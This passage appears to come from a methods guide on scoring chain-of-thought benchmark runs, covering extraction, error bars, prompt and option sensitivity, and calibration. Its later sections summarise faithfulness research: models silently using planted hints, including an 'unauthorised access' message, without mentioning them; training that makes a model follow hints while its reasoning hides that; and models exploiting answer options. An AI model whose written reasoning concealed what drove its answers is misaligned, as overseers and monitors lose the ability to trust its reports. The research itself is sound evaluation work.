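Excluding unreadable answers is fair only if they would have been right as often as the others. Often they would not, because hard questions tend to produce long chains that run into the token limit. The share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were unreadable was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge, 2.6% on MMLU and 25.2% on GPQA. If harder questions also produce more unreadable answers within a single test, excluding those answers makes the test easier.

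Whether unreadable answers are counted as wrong or excluded matters most when one prompt produces more of them than the other. Suppose a model scores 75% with direct answering and 69% with chain of thought when unreadable answers count as wrong, and the program could not read 1% of the direct answers and 8% of the chain-of-thought answers. Excluding those answers raises the scores to 75.8% and 75.0%, so the loss from chain of thought shrinks from six points to less than one.

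For the main score, counting unreadable answers as wrong is simplest because it keeps every question in the test and adds no randomness. The evaluator should also report the score with all of them counted as right, which is 82% in the example above. If the same prompt does better under both methods, the choice of method doesn't affect the comparison. In a safety test, the evaluator should use the higher score until someone has checked the unreadable answers.

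### Checking the scores

The evaluator should report the share of responses with no readable letter for each model and prompt, counting responses that hit the token limit, refusals, and finished answers without a letter separately. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* reports this share by model and by language. It was 1.5% overall and at most 4.2% for any model, so it could not have changed the main comparisons much.

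Scoring can be inaccurate even when few responses lack the final answer phrase. Only 0.1% of Qwen 3 32B's MMLU responses lacked it, yet exact matching lowered the model's score on that test by 27.9 points. The evaluator therefore also has to read some of the responses from which the program extracted an answer, especially those it marked wrong.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European language model, gives a workable size for such a sample. A person read 100 random answers from each of four tests for three models, 1,200 in all, to compare patterns and a model judge with human judgement. If a reader finds no extraction errors in 100 random answers, the true error rate is probably below 3%. That is enough to rule out a failure like Qwen's, but not precise enough to support a claim that one prompt beats another by a single point.

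All of this depends on keeping the full text of every response. Karmakar and Chatterjee had stored the original responses, so they could test their pattern repair on them. They also recommend publishing the exact scoring rule along with the prompt. With the text and the rule, another researcher can rescore the test without paying to run the models again.

Reading wrong answers by hand can also expose errors in the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several leading models had missed. On most of the 15 benchmarks they revised, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. They could not find a faulty question this way if every model's answer matched the key.

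## Measuring how stable the score is

Even with a sound extraction rule, a single score depends partly on chance and on arbitrary choices. The model might have scored differently on other questions of the same kind, on a second run, with a reworded prompt, or with the options in another order. An evaluator can measure each effect separately.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Limited set of questions | Calculate the standard error over the questions |
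| Random sampling of chains | Run the same prompt several times |
| Prompt wording | Run several reasonable wordings and compare the scores |
| Option order | Rotate the options and count how often the model's choice changes |

The usual error bar covers the questions and the sampling. It does not cover wording or option order.

### The limited set of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If the $n$ questions are independent and the model gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error is

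$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

A model that scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±5.6 points, from 74.4% to 85.6%. At the same score, the interval would be ±3.5 points on the 500 questions of PubMedQA, ±2.2 on MedQA, ±1.2 on the 4,183 questions of MedMCQA and ±0.7 on MMLU-Pro.

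The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly on an LSAT, the American law school admission test. The formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. An exact binomial interval runs from about 95% to 100%, which is more believable because the same model scored 97.2% on 1,037 questions from ten other LSATs.

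Questions that share a passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller's correction adds up, within each group $c$, how far each question's score $s_i$ lies above or below the average $\bar{s}$. It then squares the group totals and sums them, so groups that the model gets mostly right or mostly wrong count for more:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

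With Anthropic models, accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

A confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues found errors in about 5% of the GSM8K questions they checked. Adding more questions of the same quality would narrow the interval without making the score more accurate.

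### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

When an evaluator runs two prompts on the same questions, both prompts face the same easy and hard ones. A paired comparison removes this shared variation, so it can detect smaller differences. Let $b$ be the number of questions the model gets right only with the direct prompt, and $c$ the number it gets right only with chain of thought. The gain from chain of thought and its standard error are

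$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In Sadanandan and Behzadan's test of MedGemma on MedMCQA, $b$ was 750 and $c$ was 512, a loss of 5.7 points. The standard error is 0.84 points, which gives a 95% interval of 4.0 to 7.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.09 points.

For Flan-PaLM, only the unpaired calculation is possible from the two total scores. Its drop of 1.8 points on PubMedQA has a standard error of 2.6, and the interval runs from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 3.3, so the drop is within noise. A paired test would change this conclusion only if fewer than about 20 of the 500 answers had switched between right and wrong. That is unlikely, since reasoning switched 30% of MedGemma's answers. On MedMCQA, the drop of 2.9 points has a standard error of only 1.1, so it probably isn't noise.

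However, these intervals apply only to the exact prompts tested. With the simpler direct prompt, MedGemma's loss shrank to 1.1 points, below the paired interval's lower bound of 4 points.

### How many runs

Suppose the model gets question $i$ right with probability $x_i$ each time it answers. The variance of a single answer around that probability is $\sigma_i^2 = x_i(1-x_i)$. If the evaluator runs every question $K$ times and averages the results, the standard error is

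$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}$$

More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\text{Var}(x)$ equal to 1/12 and the average $\sigma^2$ equal to 1/6. On 198 questions, the standard error would be 3.6 points with one run, 2.5 with four and 2.1 with unlimited runs. An evaluator who cares only about those 198 questions can ignore the first term, but one making a claim about graduate-level science in general has to include it.

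An evaluator who runs GPQA Diamond 25 times should average the runs for each question, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. Answers to the same question are not independent, so putting all 4,950 answers into the simple formula gives a standard error that is far too small, 0.6 points at a score of 80%.

Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs agree, but it doesn't make the score more precise. In Miller's true-or-false example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can no longer reduce the error. The expected score can also change. If the chances range from 1/3 to 1 instead, it rises from 67% to 75%. Miller therefore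 advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

When a model answers directly, an evaluator with access to its probabilities can avoid sampling noise by scoring each question as the probability of the correct letter. With chain of thought, that probability depends on which chain the model sampled, so the evaluator needs extra runs.

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate the smallest difference it is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be at least

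$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two prompts' probabilities of a right answer, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average sampling variances. With Miller's illustrative values, 198 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 13 points with one run per prompt, or about 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a 3-point difference takes nearly 1,000 questions even without sampling noise, so GPQA Diamond is too small for choosing between two good phrasings.

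### Prompt wording

Prompt spread is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across reasonable wordings of the same test. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured it for ten small models, with 500 questions per test and four wordings. They left out their chain-of-thought prompt because its score depended heavily on the extraction rule. These figures are in percentage points and cover direct answering only.

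| Model | Parameters, billions | Spread on ARC-Challenge | Spread on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.1 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 7.0 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
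| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Larger models were not reliably more stable. Across these two tests and three others, the rank correlation between model size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. It also covered only models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

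The DeepSeek figures may reflect the scoring more than the wording. That model learned to reason before answering, but the test allowed it only 32 tokens and looked for the answer at the start of its output. A low spread can also mislead, because a model that guesses under every wording will look stable.

Spread also tends to grow with the number of wordings. If wording made no difference and each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected gap between the best and worst scores would be about 2.1 points for four wordings and 3.9 for 24. Spreads are comparable only when they come from similar numbers of wordings and questions.

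Wang and colleagues, who built MMLU-Pro, argue that its scores are less sensitive to prompt wording than MMLU's. They tried 24 prompts on each benchmark. Scores generally varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, with a maximum of 11, and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, with a maximum of 3.7. Chain of thought is the standard method on MMLU-Pro, but this comparison can't show how much it contributes to the stability, because the two benchmarks also differ in their questions and number of options.

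Results from reasoning models are more direct evidence that wording matters little once a model reasons well. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, varies the prompt's wording, level of detail, question position and answer format, with eight runs per prompt. The standard deviation of the prompts' average scores on MMLU-Pro was 0.41 points for Nemotron, 0.31 for a Qwen 3 reasoning model and 1.46 for GPT-OSS 20B. On GPQA, it was 0.42, 0.59 and 1.91, in the same order. If this was the 198-question Diamond set, sampling noise alone could explain the GPQA figures for Nemotron and Qwen.

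Ku tested eight reasoning models with three very different prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions from an expert persona, and an instruction to answer with only a letter. The last prompt restricted only the visible answer, so the models could still reason first. On the 1,037 LSAT questions, none of the six stronger models' scores varied by more than 0.8 points across the prompts. Most of these models scored above 96% with every prompt, which left little room for a difference.

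The results for the two small models in that study show that a short test can mislead. On the 77-question test, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.2% with the bare question and 70.1% when asked for the letter alone, a statistically significant difference. On the longer set, the same model scored 63.2% and 62.7%.

A result that isn't significant does not prove that two prompts work equally well, because the test may have been too small. Ku therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine. The small models passed none, so their scores may still differ by more than 2 points between prompts.

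The average score can stay stable even when accuracy on single questions changes a lot. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The change in wording raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on some GPQA questions by up to 60 points, but these shifts largely cancelled out over the whole test. They picked out the most extreme questions, but with 100 runs per question, sampling noise can't explain a gap that large.

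The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. *The Wording Effect* (2026) presents a program that varies a question's vocabulary, names, tone or sentence structure and checks that the right answer stays the same. It counts how often the model's answer changes from wrong to right and, separately, from right to wrong. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can answer a particular dangerous question need this detail, because the average score can stay the same while the answer to that question changes.

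### Option order

Chain of thought does not consistently make models less sensitive to the order of the options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated each question's options so that each option appeared once in every position. They counted a flip if the model did not choose the same option every time. The table gives accuracy in the original order and the flip rate, both in percent, first for direct answering and then for chain of thought.

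| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flips | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 → 89.1 | 20.3 → 13.1 | 95.8 → 96.2 | 6.1 → 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 → 86.8 | 22.5 → 21.3 | 94.5 → 94.3 | 8.4 → 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 → 75.3 | 31.2 → 33.8 | 89.4 → 91.0 | 14.2 → 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 → 65.6 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 77.2 → 83.6 | 30.0 → 31.2 |

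Reasoning clearly reduced flips for GPT-4.1 mini on both tests and increased them for Claude Haiku 4.5 on ARC-Challenge. The other five differences were within the margin of error. Llama became 6.5 points more accurate on MMLU but still changed its choice on more than half of the questions.

A model's answer can flip even if it has no preference for a position. Suppose a model picks one option 90% of the time, whatever the order. It will pick that option in all four orders only 66% of the time, so about a third of such questions will count as flips. Hanna and Feng used a temperature of zero, but even then a new order can start a different chain of thought. To separate position preference from other variation, an evaluator should also run the original order four times and compare the flip rates.

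Position bias needs its own measure. Hanna and Feng calculated each model's accuracy when the correct option was in position A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four results. For Llama on MMLU, reasoning reduced the standard deviation from 5.6 points to 0.8. The model still changed its answer as often, but it favoured particular positions less. For Qwen, the standard deviation rose from 2.3 to 3.6 points.

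In Ku's results, shuffling the LSAT options once changed 25% to 30% of the small models' answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 150 answers became wrong and 158 became right, so its score barely changed. When the small models answered a question five times, they gave the same answer every time on only 35% to 45% of questions, so ordinary randomness probably caused most of the changes. For the six stronger models, 0.5% to 6.2% of answers changed between right and wrong.

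*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a worse effect on choices that have no right answer. With chain of thought, the estimated position bias rose for three small models, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias changed direction and grew. The effect may be smaller on exam questions, which give the model more reason to prefer one option, but the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning removes the bias.

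### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To measure this, evaluators often sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|$$

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, its calibration error is 0.30. Confidence can be measured by the level the model states or by the probability it assigns to its chosen letter, and the two can differ greatly.

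Karmakar and Chatterjee prompted five small models to state their confidence after answering MMLU-Pro questions directly. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the probability the models assigned to the letter they chose. Gemma 3 4B got about 16% of the questions right, with an average stated confidence of about 94%. On easier tests, stated confidence was often much closer to accuracy.

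The wording of the confidence question also mattered. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, Llama 3.2 3B's gap fell from 60 points to 32, although the 32-point figure comes from only one version of the test prompt. The other four models' gaps changed by less than 10 points. Some replies contained no readable number. With one version of the MMLU-Pro prompt, the program could read a confidence in only 42% of Mistral 7B's replies. An evaluator should report the share of readable replies and ask for confidence in at least two ways.

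Letter probabilities also depend on how they are defined. An evaluator can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, switching between the two definitions changed the calibration error by an average of 0.149, though the model's answers stayed the same.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared letter probabilities before and after reasoning for seven models on MMLU. All seven gave their chosen letter a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration error rose for five models (from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B) and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

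Better accuracy may have offset greater confidence in those two models. To remove this effect, Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same answer with both prompts, so its accuracy was identical. Calibration error then rose for all seven models, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.07 to 0.09.

The formula for chain-of-thought answers shows why this can happen. After one chain $r$, the letter's probability is $p(a \mid q, r)$, which measures how strongly that chain points to the answer, rather than $p(a \mid q)$, the chance that the model would reach the answer by any chain. In the simplified leukaemia example, every chain leads to its letter with certainty, even though the model reaches the right answer only 60% of the time. Agreement among several sampled chains is a better estimate of $p(a \mid q)$.

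### The minimum report

A reader needs six things to judge a chain-of-thought score. The example is invented, but its figures are realistic for GPQA Diamond.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | Both prompts in full, including any worked examples |
| Number of runs | 10 per question with each prompt |
| Settings | Exact model version, thinking off, temperature 1.0, limit of 8,000 output tokens |
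| Extraction rule | Last lone letter after "Answer:"; unreadable answers count as wrong (0.6% with chain of thought, 0.2% direct) |
| Score and interval | 58.0% on 198 questions, 95% interval 53.6% to 62.4% |
| Direct-answer baseline | 49.5% on the same questions; paired difference 8.5 points, 95% interval 3.2 to 13.8 |

If the model always reasons before answering, the evaluator should say that no direct baseline is available and report the score at the lowest effort setting instead.

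If a conclusion rests on a difference of only a few points, the evaluator should also test three or four other wordings of each prompt and at least one other order of the answer options, and publish every score. A difference that disappears under another reasonable wording depends on the prompt's wording, so the evaluator should not report it as an effect of reasoning.

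## What the written reasoning shows about the answer

A correct answer in a chain-of-thought run may not come from the explanation written above it. The model could choose a letter first, from memory or from a clue in the prompt, and then write an argument that fits. On a question about a runner with rib pain, GPT-4 chose the right muscle after explaining, wrongly, that this muscle pulls the ribs down.

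Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers cannot observe that process in a large model, so they rely on indirect tests. If the steps produced the answer, changing them should change the answer. If something else in the prompt swayed the model, faithful reasoning should mention it. A chain can pass the first test and fail the second, because a model may follow its written steps even when an unmentioned hint influenced them.

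*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares measures of unfaithfulness with accuracy and finds no consistent link across datasets and models, so accuracy can't replace tests of faithfulness. Confidence can't replace them either, because reasoning also makes models more confident in their wrong answers.

### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the researcher adds something to the prompt that should have no bearing on the answer. If the model's answers shift towards the option the cue suggests, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

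Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this test in 2023, on BIG-Bench Hard. They either reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A, or added a suggested answer to the prompt. Accuracy fell by up to 36 points. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the explanations never mentioned the cue and justified whichever answer the model had picked. The Med-PaLM 2 examples contain a milder form of the first cue, since the answer to four of the five is D.

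In April 2025, Anthropic published a similar test of two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, invented metadata that contained an answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could use the answer. Some hints were right and some were wrong. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out for brevity.

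Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems to test whether relying more on its written reasoning would make it mention the hints it used more often. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, training rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios its reasoning mentioned using the hint in under 2% of cases.

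These percentages cover only answers that a hint had influenced, so they do not measure how often Claude's explanations are misleading on an ordinary benchmark. Anthropic also points out that the questions were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing.

The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Under the marking instructions in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a model grading MedQA answers gives credit only if the reasoning shows that the cue influenced the choice. A chain that reaches its answer on clinical grounds and mentions the cue at the end, as a check, gets no credit. A looser rule would give a higher rate on the same transcripts, so evaluators should publish the rule with the result.

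### Contradictions without a cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning using prompts that, like ordinary benchmark prompts, contain no planted hints. They generated 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair compares the same two things in opposite orders, so the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other no. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times, with step-by-step reasoning.

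One pair of questions compares the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

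A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. The lowest rate was 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. The rate rose slightly with the largest budget. The model had previously declined some questions for lack of information, but with the larger budget it invented reasons for an answer.

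The contradictions might also arise because reversing a question leads a model to recall different facts and then reach its answer through the reasoning it writes. Arcuschin and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they found that the lean towards yes or no was partly detectable in a model's internal states before it began to reason. A low rate of contradictions is also limited evidence that the written reasoning is faithful, because the test catches only large, one-sided contradictions and would miss a model that gives made-up reasons but consistent answers.

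*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated search that uses counterfactual experiments to find further cases, including chains that leave out important parts of a decision. An evaluator can run a similar test by hand on an exam question, for example by replacing the translocation in the leukaemia case with a normal chromosome result. If the model still chooses cytogenetics, the translocation probably did not produce its original answer, even if the explanation cited it.

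### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing those steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains per question, cut each chain off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and asked the model to answer from what remained each time. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

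The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

| Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain of thought | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 12% | 23% |
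| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 7% | 15% |
| ARC-Challenge | 88 | 90 | 5% | 11% |
| ARC-Easy | 96 | 96 | 2% | 7% |

On the school science tests, the model nearly always gave the same answer whether or not it could see its full reasoning. The accuracy gain from reasoning is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on it. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. A model can follow its reasoning closely without becoming more accurate, because the steps lead to wrong answers about as often as to right ones.

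However, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the steps or that it corrected the inserted mistake. This ambiguity also affects the result, reported in the abstract, that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, since a more capable model should be better at recovering from a mistake.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided much of the problem by using an artificial task from October 2026. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model must track them through a list of swaps and write out the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement in the chain with a different, equally possible one. Suppose the boxes should read B, A, C, D after the first swap, but the edited line reads D, A, C, B. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3, a model that relies on its text will write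 D, C, A, B, while one that silently tracks the boxes from the start will write B, C, A, D.

Xin tested 25 open models. Among the Qwen 3 models, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter versions did so 97% to 100% of the time. Gemma and Llama models showed the same rise with size. Competence explains part of the rise, because a model must be able to track the boxes to carry a false arrangement forward. But among the models that could do the task, reliance still rose with size when Xin counted only problems where the original steps had been right.

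This is the opposite of the 2023 finding, and Xin attributes the difference to the tasks. With four or more swaps, every capable model scored close to the chance level of 1 in 24 when it answered directly, so its accuracy depended on the written steps. With only two swaps, the Qwen 3 models' direct accuracy rose with size, from 9% to 58%, and Xin expects models to eventually rely less on written steps for problems this short. A large model that already knows a school science fact needs the steps even less. The experiment covers one synthetic task and models of up to 14 billion parameters with thinking turned off, so it is weak evidence about the longer chains that reasoning models write.

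Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found a similar contrast on real exam questions. They gave four small models the same MMLU questions in eight languages, then replaced one word of each chain with its opposite. On knowledge questions, the edit affected the model's probability for its original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less text for models to learn from. On reasoning questions, reliance on the chain did not rise in the same way. They suggest that models fall back on the written steps when they cannot recall the answer. The Yoruba figure is less certain because only 35% of the outputs in that language were valid, compared with 97% in English.

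Current frontier models do not always follow what they have written, even when they could. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) had models describe how objects in a picture were arranged, then replaced the picture with one that contradicted the description. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the new picture. At least two of them reasoned again before answering, which gave them a chance to notice the conflict. Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning off, answered from their descriptions.

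### A right answer hidden in a wrong chain

The written text can also leave out useful information that the model has computed. This seems to be the case for Llama 3.1 8B. Mehrafarin and Konstas adjusted its hidden states and raised the accuracy of its direct answers from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with chain of thought. What this result can support depends on how they built the adjustment.

They built a separate direction for each question. About 17% of the states from Llama's own chains were successes, meaning that they led to the right answer when inserted into the direct prompt. With $c^{+}$ as the average of a question's successes and $c^{-}$ as the average of its failures, the direction for that question was

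$$d \propto c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

Steering Llama in this direction produced the right answer to 64% of the questions it had got wrong with both ordinary prompts. A chain that ends on the wrong letter can therefore pass through states that would have led to the right one, and its text may not show this.

Each direction was built partly from the answer key, so the result does not show that the model already encoded 85% of the answers. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", a state that merely favours "yes" counts as a success, and steering towards it produces the right answer without any reasoning. When the directions were averaged over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions included in the average, as expected if each direction mostly encoded the answer to its own question.

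The GSM8K results fit that account less well. The steered model wrote short calculations, using 39 tokens per question compared with 179 for ordinary chain of thought, so the direction seems to have prompted some working as well as a final number. For lettered questions, a simple check would be to reorder the options after building the direction. If the model still chose the right option under its new letter, the direction would have to contain more than the letter.

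### The options as clues

A chain of thought can be faithful and still describe a method that the test's author did not intend. Suppose a question asks for a positive number $x$ such that $x^2 - 5x = 24$, and offers 4, 6, 8 and 9. A model can try each in turn and stop at 8 without knowing how to solve the equation. On other questions, it can rule out three options and choose the fourth without being able to explain why it is right. A model that answers directly has little room to use either method, so part of the gain from reasoning may come from checking or eliminating the options.

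In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured this by changing what 27 models saw, and when they saw it, on 15 benchmarks.

| What the model sees | What the score includes |
|---|---|
| Question and options, then it reasons | Solving the problem, plus any help from the options |
| Question only; it reasons and answers freely | Solving the problem without that help |
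| Question only while it reasons; then the options, for an immediate choice | Solving the problem, then matching the result to an option |
| Options only, then it reasons | Clues in the options themselves |

On questions that a program could mark in both forms, models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. Lucky guesses account for some of this. If $A_{MC}$ is the accuracy with $k$ options and $A_{FT}$ the accuracy on free answers, the excess beyond guessing is

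$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

If a model scores 60% without options and 90% with four options, guessing on the questions it could not solve would account for 10 points of the gain, leaving an excess of 20 points. Nearly every model had a positive excess, and it was generally larger for reasoning models. Some of the excess may come from strict marking, since the program rejected free answers that included extra, incorrect digits. Models also sometimes picked the option closest to a wrong result, but this explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

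The harder options in MMLU-Pro reduced how much most models gained from seeing the options alone, compared with MMLU. But reasoning models could still exploit MMLU-Pro more than ordinary models could exploit MMLU. Replacing one option with a statement that no other option was correct lowered most models' scores, typically by 2 to 15 points. This statement was the right answer to a quarter of the questions, so models could no longer assume that one of the specific answers had to be right.

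Correcting for guessing can change how a result should be read. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports that adding seven options to questions about what characters in a story believe raised accuracy from 33% to 45% for Gemma 4 31B and from 25% to 37% for Qwen 3 32B, and treats part of this gain as consistent with elimination. But if the models had only guessed at random among the seven options on the questions they couldn't otherwise solve, they would have scored about 43% and 36%, so the average scores alone are almost no evidence that they did more than guess on those questions.

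Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, removed the questions from three benchmarks and gave models only the answer options. All 12 models still scored well above chance, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing.

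Some of the methods for answering without the question were crude. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the model chose the glass bottle.

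More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues argue that this takes real knowledge, so success without the question does not always mean that a benchmark is faulty. Their evidence of how the models chose answers comes from the models' own reasoning, which passed three basic faithfulness checks but might still omit a cruder shortcut. The engine example is stronger evidence because changing one option changed the result.

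Delaying the options can also show when they help. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) did this with AI agents that search through a video before answering questions about it. Nearly all the advantage of multiple choice came from selecting an answer at the end, and little came from a better search. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem unaided should withhold the options until the model has finished reasoning, and report that score alongside the ordinary one. This works only for questions that make sense without their options. A reasoning model may also start reasoning again when the options appear, unless the evaluator can turn thinking off for that step.

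### When the model cannot do without the steps

The cue experiments mostly used questions that a model could answer without writing anything. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes chains of thought look less informative than they are. If a task takes more computation than a model can do without writing, the model has to write down intermediate results, where a reader can see them.

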